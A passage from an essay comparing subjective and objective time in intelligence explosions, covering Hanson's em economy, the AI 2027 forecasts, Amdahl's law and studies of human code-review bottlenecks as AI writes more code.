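If the times between successive improvements add up to infinity, only finitely many improvements can happen before any given date, and finitely many finite improvements make a finite total. If capability has an upper bound, even infinitely many improvements cannot make it infinite. If the times have a finite sum and capability has no upper bound, capability passes every level before that total time has elapsed.

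A large gain per step cannot make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. Suppose the *n*th generation takes 1/*n* years. These times shrink towards zero, but their sum is infinite, so there is no singularity even if each step multiplies capability, *A*, by 2^*A*. If the *n*th generation takes 1/*n*^1.01 years instead, the sum is finite, and a singularity occurs even if the *n*th step adds only 1/*n* to *A*.

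With a month in the factory, every generation takes longer than a month, so the first condition fails however well the engineers use their 85 years. Growth can still be faster than exponential if each generation improves on the last by a larger factor than before. The doubling time can even fall towards zero, since a thousandfold gain in a month is about ten doublings. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore treats growth that is faster than exponential but not singular as the normal case, although it seemed a curiosity in earlier models with continuous equations.

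The paper also gives reasons to expect a minimum generation time in practice. Designing a successor to the ultraviolet lithography used to print the finest chips takes decades, while designing a better way to train a model takes months. Some improvement loops take seconds, such as rewriting the software around a fixed AI model, but their gains would probably run out soon if nothing else improved. In the paper's expected course, growth is exponential at human speed, then its rate rises as generation times fall, then it becomes exponential again at machine speed, and finally it levels off.

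None of this would reassure an outsider much. As the paper points out, even a tenfold speed-up of research, with no singularity and no change in the shape of the curve, would bring a decade's progress every year.

### Minds that also become more intelligent

Like Hutter, Chalmers distinguished speed from intelligence, but he thought a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion would work well together. In his combined version, a machine needs two subjective years to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. If this could go on indefinitely, speed and intelligence would both pass every finite level within four objective years.

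On the subjective clock, speed again doubles at regular intervals, which the engineers don't notice, but they can still notice the growth in intelligence. After 34 subjective years and 17 generations, the latest minds are about five times as intelligent as the first. An engineer who kept her original mind and moved to faster hardware would be unable to solve some problems that her newest colleagues could, however much subjective time she took. Using another clock would change the measured rate of progress but not this difference in ability.

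If speed then reaches its ceiling while intelligence keeps rising, intelligence rises by 10 per cent every eight minutes for outsiders and every two years for the engineers.

The figure of 10 per cent deserves some caution. Chalmers assumed for simplicity that intelligence has a numerical measure, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains why the choice of measure matters. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players. Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, so the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. The engineers could similarly disagree about whether their progress was steady or accelerating, even though they would agree on which minds could solve which problems.

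More intelligent engineers might also need less thought for each new computer. Chalmers kept the time at two subjective years per generation, but Solomonoff suggested in an afterthought to his paper that a machine with *n* times the processing capacity would be much more than *n* times as productive in science, because its parts could share ideas far better than separate people can. But each doubling might instead need more thought than the last, as the easier improvements run out. Suppose the first doubling takes two years of thought, and the thought needed changes by a constant factor from one doubling to the next.

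| Thought needed for each doubling | On the objective clock | On the subjective clock |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much as for the last | Infinite speed after 8 years | Doublings come ever more slowly |
| The same as for the last | Infinite speed after 4 years | A doubling every 2 years, without end |
| The last amount divided by 1.1 | Infinite speed after 3 years and 8 months | Infinite speed after 22 years |

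In the first row, outsiders see explosive progress while the engineers complain that progress is dwindling. In the last row, the engineers would reach a singularity even as measured by their own clocks, which speed alone could never produce.

That last row requires the amount of thought needed to design a new computer to shrink towards zero. By the hundred-and-first doubling, the engineers would have to finish a design in 76 subjective minutes, and later in less than a second. If every design takes at least some minimum amount of thought, the engineers never reach infinite speed on their own clock, just as the month in the factory prevents them from reaching it on the outsiders' clock.

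## Hanson's economy of brain emulations

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) describes a whole economy of emulated minds, which he calls ems, with wages, rents, bosses and retirement. He assumes that people can copy ems as easily as any other file, but don't understand brains well enough to redesign them usefully beyond a limited set of tweaks. He then applies standard economics, physics and social science, and for each unknown quantity he picks the most likely value or a simple one that makes the analysis easier.

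In Hanson's scenario, a typical brain emulation, or em, runs about 1,000 times faster than a human, the economy doubles in a month or less, and the era lasts a year or two of calendar time. Humans lose their jobs but own much of the capital and live on the income from it. Hanson assumes that ordinary AI will be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive, an assumption that now looks doubtful. But the relation between subjective and objective time would be the same for any minds that work, save and trade at different speeds.

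### Why the economy grows so fast

In *Brain emulation economies* (2015), Hanson argued that a shortage of skilled workers holds back growth today. An owner who keeps adding machines gets less from each new one because there are too few people to run them. In an em economy, factories could make the computers that run new ems as quickly as they make other machines, so labour and capital would grow together. Hanson thought such an economy could double in a month, a week or even less, as long as land and raw materials remained plentiful. He lists the idea that the em economy grows fast because its workers think fast among the myths about growth.

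Fast thinking adds little to this partly because of the price of speed. *Fast Em Bosses* estimates that the hardware for an em costs roughly in proportion to its speed, up to perhaps a million times human speed. So, as in Hutter's virtual world, running an em faster produces no more thought per calendar day than using the same hardware to run more ems.

Ems therefore choose their speeds for other reasons. One fast em can write a whole large program that slower ems would have to divide up and coordinate. A project is also worth hurrying if it would otherwise last a good part of a doubling time. Ems who often talk to each other want similar speeds, so Hanson expects speeds to clump at standard values about a factor of eight apart. He also expects ems to rest at higher speeds than they work. An em who moves up one standard speed for an eight-hour sleep is away from work for only an hour of its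 colleagues' time, and the sleep costs no more than it would have at working speed.

In *Variations*, a later chapter of the book, Hanson puts the typical em speed within a factor of four of 1,000 times human speed. He adds that the first ems would run at about human speed, but that most would soon move to the faster standard.

### Slower growth for faster minds

If the economy doubles every *D* objective years, an agent with speed factor *s* lives through *sD* subjective years per doubling. If it doubles every month, *D* is 1/12.

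| Speed factor | Subjective time per doubling | Growth per subjective year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 month | 4,096-fold |
| 180 | 15 years | 4.7% |
| 250 | 21 years | 3.4% |
| 1,000 | 83 years | 0.8% |
| 4,000 | 333 years | 0.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 83,000 years | Less than 0.001% |

The world economy has lately doubled about every 15 years. Hanson's economy grows 180 times faster, but the typical em thinks 1,000 times faster than we do and so sees growth more than five times slower than ours. Growth would seem as fast as ours only to an em at *s* = 180. At *s* = 12,000 it would seem as slow as it was in the farming era, when the economy doubled about every thousand years by Hanson's estimate.

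A human sees the economy grow 4,096-fold in one year and nearly 17 million-fold in two. Over the same period, the typical em lives through one to two thousand years of history.

The economy grows slowly in an em's subjective time partly because of the speed Hanson chose for ems. He thinks minds become inflexible with experience, so an em can compete with younger workers for a few subjective centuries at most. If an em runs much slower than 1,000 times human speed, its job changes before its career ends. At about 1,000 times, a subjective lifetime of work fits into one doubling of the economy, and what the em learned in training stays useful until it retires.

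Economic growth is also a poor measure of how much changes in an em's life. Much of the growth consists of more ems and machines, and wages stay close to the cost of renting hardware, so an em's income does not double every 83 subjective years. If half of the growth came from added labour and capital and half from innovation, innovation would take about 167 subjective years to double productivity. Many ems would see no growth, because most are temporary copies that their makers delete or retire after a short task. A copy that works for one subjective hour at *s* = 1,000 exists for 3.6 seconds of objective time.

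Hanson writes that human lives change little in this period, even though human investors would see the most extreme growth. Most of that growth takes place in em cities, far from where people live. His colleague Bryan Caplan found this bizarre. He replied on the economics website Econlib that becoming fabulously wealthy and stopping work almost overnight is a great change, and asked how happy these people would be and how many children they would have. Caplan seems right. A human's days would still last as long as before, but a person's circumstances can change completely within a year even if they think no faster.

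### Interest and impatience

Investments grow with calendar time, whoever owns them. If the return on capital equals the growth rate of the economy, a human who invests 1,000 dollars for a year of her own time gets back about 4.1 million dollars. An em at *s* = 1,000 who invests the same amount for a year of its own time gets back 1,008 dollars.

How much each of them would save depends on their impatience. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, used a standard equation:

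return on capital = *ρ* + *σg*

Here *ρ* is the rate at which people discount the future, *g* is the growth rate of their consumption and *σ* measures how strongly they prefer to keep consumption even over time. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish say that every theory of how economies develop over time has some form of this equation at its core. Hanson took *ρ* to be about 3 per cent a year and *σ* to be about 1. If consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, savers then need a return of about 5 per cent a year.

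Money that doubles every month earns 8.3 times its value per calendar year when it compounds continuously, or 8.3/*s* per subjective year. If an em keeps a human's impatience and applies it to its own clock, the equation gives the growth it would choose for its consumption:

*g* = 8.3/*s* − 0.03

Consumption would stay constant for an agent with a speed factor *s* of about 277. A slower agent would save to consume more later. An em at *s* = 1,000 would spend down its capital, and its consumption would fall by about 2 per cent per subjective year. Slow agents would therefore lend to fast ones, and capital would collect in the hands of humans and slow ems, unless so many fast ems wanted to borrow that they drove up the return on capital.

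But impatience may not follow the subjective clock. The essay that introduced subjective relativity argued that faster minds would turn inward and lose interest in colonising space, because distances and waits would seem vast to them. A commenter objected that this seemed to tie the discount rate to the speed of thought, and thought the natural rate depends instead on how long an agent expects to live and how far ahead it can predict its surroundings. The essay's author denied meaning to tie discount rates to speed of thought and largely agreed about expected lifetime, but found it hard to show that the connection must always hold.

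The objection could reverse the em's decision. Suppose the em civilisation has a constant hazard rate of 0.5 per calendar year, and so survives for two years on average. This risk gives a human a strong reason to discount the future, though a weak one compared with a return of 830 per cent. For an em at *s* = 1,000, the same risk is only 0.05 per cent per subjective year. An em that discounted only for this risk would save, since its capital earns 0.8 per cent per subjective year, but one that discounted at 3 per cent per subjective year would not.

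Hanson's explanation of the human discount rate suggests it might not last among ems. In his 1998 paper he traced the rate to evolution. Because a child carries only half of a parent's genes, selection would make a parent value resources for a child one generation later about half as much as resources now. Halving once every 23 years gives a rate of 3 per cent a year. An em reproduces by making exact copies, so this reason to prefer the present disappears. The first ems would still have the impatience of the people whose brains they came from, but over many subjective generations the more patient ems would accumulate more of the capital.

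Planning horizons can also be short in objective time but long in subjective time. A payment due in a year is worth 1/4,096 of the same payment today, so nobody would pay much extra for a building that lasts ten years instead of one. Hanson therefore expects buildings and equipment to become less durable. A building that stands for three months would seem flimsy to a human, but it would last 250 subjective years for an em at *s* = 1,000.

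### Conversation, cities and bodies

The speed of light also limits ems, because it stays the same when minds speed up. Hanson estimates that ems can meet comfortably in virtual reality when the signal delay is shorter than their reaction time. Ems at *s* = 1,000 must therefore be within about 15 kilometres of each other. Light crosses that distance and back in a ten-thousandth of a second, or a tenth of a subjective second. The maximum distance is inversely proportional to the ems' speed.

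| Speed factor | Greatest distance for easy conversation | Subjective delay over 20,000 km, one way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,000 km | 0.07 seconds |
| 180 | 83 km | 12 seconds |
| 1,000 | 15 km | 67 seconds |
| 8,000 | 1.9 km | 9 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 15 metres | 18.5 hours |

The delays in the last column are for light travelling in a straight line through empty space, and signals in optical fibre would take longer. Twenty thousand kilometres is about halfway round the earth.

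Hanson uses this to predict the size of em cities. He wrote in *Brain emulation economies* that doubling the population of a city in 2015 tended to raise output per person by 10 per cent, but also raised traffic congestion costs per person by 34 per cent. Ems could avoid most of the traffic by meeting in virtual reality without moving their hardware, so he expects most of them to live in a few enormous cities, or perhaps just one.

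Caplan doubted this, since telecommuting had done little to change cities and virtual beings have less reason to live near each other. Hanson replied in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that virtual reality would replace in-person meetings almost perfectly, but only at short distances, because fast ems notice delays even across a city. He added that perhaps a fifth of ems would do physical work and that all of them would need hardware somewhere. His argument about distance depends on ems running fast, because at *s* = 1 two ems could talk easily from different continents, which would remove one of the main reasons for packing them into a city.

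As a city of fast ems grows, conversation across it eventually becomes awkward. On flat ground, an em that thinks ten times faster has only a hundredth of the area within easy talking range. Hanson expects ems to deal with this partly by slowing down. As cities spread during the era, typical speeds might gradually fall, because ems would give up some speed to talk to more people. Faster ems would gather in city centres, although the very fastest would often be on the outskirts.

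Ems with physical bodies face a similar choice. A short limb naturally swings back and forth faster than a long one, so a mind should be about fast enough to control its body. Hanson gives an em at *s* = 1,000 a body about a millimetre tall. This removes most of the subjective waiting for limbs to move, but other physical processes still don't match the mind's speed. A stone dropped from head height lands after 0.6 seconds for a person and about 19 subjective seconds for an em 1.7 millimetres tall, so gravity seems much weaker to the em. Wind seems stronger. Transport takes so long on the em's clock, even across a city, that Hanson expects very local production and hardly any space travel. A cargo that takes six months to reach another planet is in transit for 500 subjective years, during which money left in the economy would have grown 64-fold.

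The subjective relativity essay suggests that such delays would also make cultures diverge. When news travelled on foot or horseback, local customs and language changed faster than the changes could spread, so dialects became separate languages. Telegraphs and later networks brought distant people back into conversation. Much faster thought would make the delays feel long again, and at *s* = 1,000,000 the essay compares the result to the Roman Empire or to America before the Civil War.

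For Hanson's typical em, a message halfway round the world takes about a minute of subjective time, which rules out easy conversation but seems unlikely to prevent a common culture. Even at *s* = 1,000,000, the message arrives within a subjective day, much sooner than a letter crossed the Roman Empire. Limited bandwidth could matter more, since at that speed a gigabit-per-second link delivers only a kilobit per subjective second. At *s* = 1,000,000,000, the message would take over two subjective years, and the comparison with early history becomes more convincing.

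Differences in speed could divide neighbours much sooner. During a human's month-long holiday, ems at *s* = 1,000 live through 83 years of new slang, fashions and quarrels. A slow em can temporarily move to faster hardware for a meeting at no extra cost per subjective hour, but it still has to catch up on everything it missed.

### Fast bosses and slow retirees

Hanson expects speed to become a mark of rank because ems pay for it. In *Fast Em Bosses* he reasoned that an em gains most from extra speed in a negotiation or an argument, where it can think through more replies than the other side. Organisations would therefore put their fastest minds at the top. One very fast em might hold a thousand or more management posts at once and own much of the firm. Subordinates would temporarily speed up to meet with it, and might have to let it inspect their emotions directly while it kept its own hidden.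 Because ems would cluster at certain speeds, these differences in rank would resemble a class system.

A subordinate emulation's days stay ordinary however fast its boss runs, but a boss running eight times faster has eight hours to prepare for every hour the subordinate experiences.

Ems who can no longer compete for work retire at low speeds, which high interest rates make cheap. If money doubles every month and an em's running cost is proportional to its speed, a retiree at *s* = 1 can live indefinitely on the interest from savings equal to 44 days of its living costs. A retiree at *s* = 1,000 would need savings equal to 120 subjective years of its living costs.

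Running an em more slowly saves money only up to a point. Grace (2015) explained in *Time flies when robots rule the earth* how Hanson estimated the slowest sensible speed. An em at half the speed needs about half the computing power but just as much memory to store its mind. Once memory accounts for most of the cost, slowing down further saves little. The slowest ems should therefore run at about the speed where computing and memory cost the same. The two prices have historically fallen at similar rates, so their present ratio is a rough guide to the future one.

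A calculation using brain figures from Katja Grace and her colleagues at the research group AI Impacts put the slowest speed of a brain emulation, or em, between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of a ten-billionth. Grace wrote that at such rates "immortality looks a lot like dying," and pointed out that an em running at the middle speed since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year.

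In an em era of two years, a retiree at a millionth of human speed lives through about one subjective minute. At a ten-billionth, it lives through six thousandths of a second, which is too short for a thought. Such an em would in effect jump to whatever follows the era, if anyone is still running its hardware by then. Each subjective year costs about the same at any speed above the minimum, so a retiree with a fixed sum to spend can earn interest for longer by running slowly, but this also exposes it to more calendar years in which its civilisation might collapse.

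Hanson called the slow retirees ghosts in *The Ghosts Of Em*. They would respond slowly, have little influence and remain stuck in old habits, and working ems could usually ignore them. He calculated that cost stays proportional to speed over at least a trillionfold range of speeds. An em whose career and investments fail can therefore keep cutting its expenses by slowing down for a very long time before erasure is its only option.

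### Could an economy double every month?

Caplan did not dispute the arithmetic of the two clocks, and used it in a separate argument about the danger ems would pose to humans. But he rejected the monthly doubling of the economy. In his first review on Econlib (2016), he called it the book's craziest claim and said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's present growth rate.

Hanson had two main arguments for the figure. The first was based on 3D printers, some of which could make about half their own parts in three days. If machines could make the other half as fast, a printer could reproduce itself in a week. If those parts took ten times longer, it would need five weeks. Hanson inferred that today's manufacturing could copy itself in a few weeks to a few months. The second argument extrapolated from history. Farming economies grew far faster than foraging ones, and industrial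 economies grew far faster again. Another jump of similar size would give a doubling time between a week and a month.

Caplan found the printer argument superficially appealing but thought it left out hundreds of bottlenecks. Planning rules alone might slow construction. Natural resources or good locations could run short, and if ems were bad at even one crucial task, humans would have to do it at their usual speed. He gave the historical argument no weight, because almost all fantastic claims are false and this one was especially fantastic.

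In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that one could have used the same reasoning to rule out the jumps from foraging to farming and from farming to industry. Obstacles probably did delay both, but people eventually overcame them. He accepted that regulation and other obstacles might delay the em economy too, but his book is mainly about what happens after it arrives. He also thought a city or nation would have a strong motive to remove the obstacles if doing so might let it dominate the world.

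Caplan answered that a monthly doubling requires people to overcome "an accelerating series of bottlenecks". He thought a one-in-a-million chance of such growth would be generous, even if ems arrived. He predicted that at least 95 per cent of economists who study growth empirically would agree.

Hanson's reply shows that a bottleneck need not last forever, but not how quickly people could remove one after another. His 1998 paper made a similar point to Caplan's, arguing that production needs many kinds of input, so greatly improving one usually adds little to output, and that slow physical processes could become bottlenecks when computing speeds up. He concluded that a single technology was unlikely to cause very fast growth soon, because it would have to improve almost every form of capital. Ems come closer to meeting that condition than most inventions, since nearly every industry uses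 skilled labour. However, they would not directly speed up a furnace or the curing of concrete, and the printer estimate does not establish how long the missing half of the parts would take.

Caplan's odds still seem too extreme. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, which analyses AI and robots rather than ems, concludes that the amount of physical labour could eventually double in days or weeks. Growth would reach that speed in stages, with AI first directing human workers, followed by autonomous robot factories and finally nanotechnology. This suggests that very fast growth would follow a series of changes in manufacturing rather than begin as soon as software minds become cheap. The forecast does not refute Caplan's prediction about ordinary growth economists, because it comes from researchers who specialise in such scenarios.

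Hanson gave similar estimates in a later interview on The Jim Rutt Show, with the economy doubling monthly and ems typically running at about 1,000 times human speed. He said that an em would experience roughly a subjective century per doubling, after which it would need to retire.

If Caplan is right, the economy would seem even more static to a fast em. Doubling today's growth rate would shorten the doubling time from 15 calendar years to about seven and a half, which is 7,500 subjective years at *s* = 1,000. But ems would then have less reason to run so fast. If they only wanted to fit a century-long career between doublings, a speed factor of 13 would be enough.

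## AI-assisted research and software: faster workers, unchanged waits

Hanson's ems are hypothetical, but AI systems already write software and help with research. They produce text and code much faster than people, while experiments take as long as before and human reviewers work no faster. Current AI work is therefore a real but incomplete case of an agents-only speed-up.

### Fast thought, many copies and finished work

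Someone who calls an AI system fast may mean that a single copy thinks quickly, that many copies work at once, or that the system finishes a lot of work. The speed factor *s* measures only how fast a single copy thinks.

Language models write one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it, like the steps in the three-body calculation. A thousand copies can write a thousand separate proofs in the time one copy takes to write one, but they can't write a single proof a thousand times faster.

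Copies of a worker can sometimes shorten a sequence of steps by trying several possibilities at once, but each further reduction takes many more copies. Suppose one of 1,024 successive changes to a program introduced a fault, and a worker needs an hour to check any one version. A single worker halves the range of suspect changes with each check and finishes in ten hours. Three copies working at once cut the range to a quarter each hour and finish in five. Finishing in two hours takes 31 copies, and finishing in one takes 1,023. A single worker who thinks ten times faster also finishes in one hour.

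Forecasts often combine faster workers with more of them. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research and by September 2027 runs 300,000 copies of a model at about 50 times human thinking speed. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defends the emphasis on speed, arguing that even if adding researchers no longer helps, making the same researchers think faster should still help somewhat. The search for the fault supports this, but only because the checks consist of thinking. If each check were an hour-long computer test, the fast worker would again need ten hours, and the 1,023 copies would finish first if they had enough computers.

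### Words per second as a measure of subjective time

A model's output speed is easy to measure, but expressing it as a multiple of human speed requires a figure for how fast humans think. *AI 2027* uses ten words per second, so its *Compute Forecast* supplement equates fifty times human speed with 500 words per second. Another supplement, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), projects that a leading company could run 200,000 automated researchers in 2027 at about 400 tokens per second each, and a smaller number at up to 2,000 on specialised chips.

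Other standards give very different answers. The table assumes three quarters of a word per token, a speaking speed of 150 words per minute and a typing speed of 40. Its lowest rate is the one Tang and colleagues used to tie their simulated clock to the length of a model's reasoning.

| Output speed | *s* against ten words per second | *s* against speech | *s* against typing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens per second | 5 | 19 | 72 |
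| 400 tokens per second | 30 | 120 | 450 |
| 2,000 tokens per second | 150 | 600 | 2,250 |

Choosing between the columns would not settle how fast a model thinks, because a word of output doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of thought. A model may write a thousand words of reasoning about a question that a person answers at a glance, then produce in seconds a program that would take the same person a day. *AI 2027* also imagines models that pass long lists of numbers, instead of words, from one step of thought to the next, with perhaps a thousand times as much information in each step. Words per second would be a poor measure of how fast such a model thinks.

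An AI's working speed can be measured by timing whole tasks instead of counting words. Kokotajlo and Lifland define their "superhuman coder" partly by its ability to finish coding tasks 30 times faster than a company's best programmer, and they add that it need not write or think 30 times faster. But the time a task takes includes waiting for programs to run, and a more skilled worker can finish sooner because they need to think less.

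METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task the model completes about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* reports that, according to METR, Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours. Calculating a speed-up from this horizon requires the model's own working time as well. Subjective time in the full sense also requires experience, and none of these measures settles whether a language model experiences anything.

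### Amdahl's law on two clocks

Even an agreed speed factor would not tell us how much sooner a project ends. That also depends on how much of the project gets faster. Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out what a faster component gains them, gives the answer:

speed-up = 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original time spent on work that gets faster, and *s* is how many times faster that work gets. If *p* = 0.8 and *s* = 50, the overall speed-up is 1/(0.2 + 0.016), or about 4.6. It can't exceed 5, however large *s* is, because the remaining fifth of the time doesn't shrink.

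Take a project of 100 hours, of which 80 are thinking and 20 are waiting for experiments.

| *s* | Objective length | Speed-up | Length on the worker's clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 hours | 1 | 100 hours |
| 5 | 36 hours | 2.8 | 180 hours |
| 50 | 21.6 hours | 4.6 | 1,080 hours |
| 1,000 | 20.1 hours | 4.98 | 20,080 hours |

The worker who runs fifty times faster finishes the project 4.6 times sooner in outside time. In the worker's subjective time, the project lasts almost eleven times as long as before, and waiting takes up 93 per cent of it. A one-week training run lasts 50 subjective weeks.

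These waits add to the worker's subjective time only if it keeps thinking. A language model that produces no tokens until the results arrive skips the wait, like the chip engineers who paused themselves. The delay still affects what it can achieve by a given date.

Amdahl's law also treats the slow part as taking a fixed time, but many delays in research are queues. An experiment may need a certain amount of computing, so it ends sooner if the company gives it more chips, but those chips can't run another team's experiment in the meantime. A faster worker who requests more experiments per day also makes the queue longer for everyone else.

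### A year of research every week

In the September 2027 passage of *AI 2027*, the 300,000 copies form a corporation within the corporation, where "a year passes every week". This describes subjective time at *s* = 50. The scenario separately claims that all this labour speeds up algorithmic progress by "only" about 50 times, because OpenBrain is short of computing power for experiments.

By Amdahl's law, researchers who think fifty times faster would progress fifty times faster through speed alone only if they never had to wait. In the scenario, the copies make up for the waiting because there are a great many of them and each is better at AI research than any human. They therefore see about as much progress per subjective year as human researchers used to see per calendar year. A uniform speed-up would give them the same result, but here their computers have not sped up at all.

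Earlier in the story, the copies experience much more subjective time for the same amount of progress. In March 2027, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human programmer working at 30 times the speed, but algorithms improve only four times faster. A year's worth of algorithmic progress therefore takes three months for outsiders and seven and a half subjective years for the copies.

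Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how much the shortage of computing power would slow research. If everyone in a company works 30 times faster on the same computers, each has a thirtieth as much computing power per subjective hour. They assumed that researchers with a tenth of their present computing power would progress at 40 per cent of their present rate, extended this to 22 per cent for researchers with a thirtieth, and multiplied by 30 to get a speed-up of about 7. The evidence for the 40 per cent is thin. Six AI safety researchers gave a median of 60 per cent in an informal poll, and Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this because they expected work at the leading companies to need more computing power.

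By the end of the scenario, according to Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, AI research runs 2,500 times faster than it would without AI. The article calls this colossal and says it would help if the scenario listed the activities that make up AI research. The list matters because, under Amdahl's law, the activities that can't be sped up limit the overall gain. However fast researchers could think, to reach a factor of 2,500 they would have to eliminate or shorten their waits until these took no more than 0.04 per cent of the original working time, or 48 minutes in a year of 2,000 hours.

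Progress so far appears slower than in the AI 2027 scenario. A comment thread on Second Thoughts quotes a claim that, by the AI 2027 team's own estimate, AI had sped up its own development by only 17 per cent as much as they had predicted by then. One commenter replied that the estimate is partly an educated guess, because nobody can observe the speed-up directly.

### Reviewers who stay at human speed

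Studies of real work count changes to code, published programs or points on a scale of capability. They do not measure subjective time, but they can show where work piles up when one part of it gets faster.

The most detailed evidence comes from a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year by using AI. Output meant merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. It estimated the effect of AI by comparing each developer's output before and after they adopted it, and allowed for wider trends by comparing them with colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months.

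Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Only part of the rise was due to AI. The team's main estimate is that AI use multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. The company's total volume grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as much to review.

The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, these shares imply that the number with a human comment still rose by about two thirds, roughly as much as the number of reviewers did. The number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

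The reviewers resemble Hutter's analyst when her environment speeds up but she does not. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled.

After adjusting for size, pull requests the company labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merging than others by the same author in the same month. This comparison can't prove that AI authorship caused the delay, since the changes may have differed in other ways. It may also understate the problem, because the company began approving some changes automatically. He and colleagues found no sudden rise in reversed changes, but they had no data on service failures or how hard the code would be to maintain.

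*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found similar signs in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations, with between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. By the end of the period, at least 17 per cent of pull requests showed traces of AI use. People reviewed these less often than the others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Human comments per thousand lines of code fell for every kind of pull request, including those without traces of AI. Reviewers may therefore have less attention left for human work too, although the data don't show why comments declined.

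Anthropic reports that its model Claude writes about 80 per cent of its code, and human review has become the bottleneck there too. The company called this a textbook example of Amdahl's law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

### From code to finished programs

A merged change must still be released before most people can use it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied both writing and releasing code in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers around the time of adoption, and counted commits, the individual changes that programmers save as they build a program. The cumulative increase in commits was 40 per cent with tools that complete lines of code, 140 per cent once developers also used interactive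 coding agents, and 180 per cent with agents that work on their own. Releases, the versions that developers publish, increased much less.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and a value near zero means that each is of little use without more of the other. As an illustration, give AI effort *A* and human effort *H* equal weight, and write *e* for the elasticity. A standard formula for output is then

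*Y* = (½*Aʳ* + ½*Hʳ*)^(1/*r*), where *r* = 1 − 1/*e*

Amdahl's law for *p* = 0.5 is the case *e* = 0.5. If *A* grows 2.8-fold while *H* stays the same, output rises by 47 per cent under Amdahl's law but only 24 per cent when *e* = 0.25. With unlimited AI effort, output would double under Amdahl's law but rise by only 26 per cent when *e* = 0.25. These figures assume equal weights, so they are not estimates for the software industry. They show that human bottlenecks can hold back output even more than Amdahl's law suggests, for example if extra code gives people extra work.

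Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps across four app marketplaces but no increase in total use, which is limited by users' time however fast programmers work.

Some of the gap between commits and releases may close later because, as Quartz (2026) noted, developers may publish code weeks or months after writing it. Quartz also noted that the study covered public projects rather than companies' internal software. How fast work feels can be a poor guide to its speed. In a METR trial that Quartz described, developers believed that AI had made them 20 per cent faster when they had taken 19 per cent longer. METR later found some evidence of a speed-up with newer tools but considered that evidence unreliable.

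### Whether faster research speeds itself up

A bottleneck in one project need not stop the whole field from accelerating, because better AI can help to build the next generation. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked when this feedback would be strong enough to sustain an acceleration without more people or computing power. Their condition multiplies three responses:

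- how much algorithms improve when research effort grows
- how much effective research effort grows when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms improve

Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. Acceleration sustains itself if their product exceeds 1.

They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score, and calculated that each extra point would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. They roughly estimated that each point has raised it by 9 per cent since coding agents arrived, and that this figure is rising. Over ten points, productivity would grow 2.4-fold at 9 per cent per point and fourfold at 15 per cent. The condition therefore did not seem to hold yet, though the estimate relies on limited reports of how much AI helps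 engineers.

The need for experiments could still limit how much AI research speeds up. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments rather than the final training of its models. If the number of experiments AI researchers need grows in proportion to their ideas, extra thinking soon adds little without more computing. An earlier attempt to measure how far labour can replace experimental computing was inconclusive, so the extent of this limit remains one of the main uncertainties.

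They also describe temporary growth spurts, which follow the logic of Amdahl's law. Suppose training a model requires two processes that use the same amount of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any computing, the total would only halve. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall until AI could improve the other process.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly separates fast progress from self-amplifying progress. Its "reproduction number" compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress becomes harder. When this number is above 1, the effects of an improvement compound from one development cycle to the next. Raising research productivity in general can speed up progress without changing the number. The paper lists the length of a development cycle among the quantities researchers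 should measure, and that length would include any fixed wait in each generation.

Automation might also overcome such bottlenecks. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues found in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026) that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. In one simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere led to a singularity within six years. The result depends on continuing to automate whatever holds progress back. Two of Cunningham's team also wrote in a note for METR (2026) that an acceleration might fade for several reasons, but that none had overwhelming evidence behind it.

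### Redesigning the work to wait less

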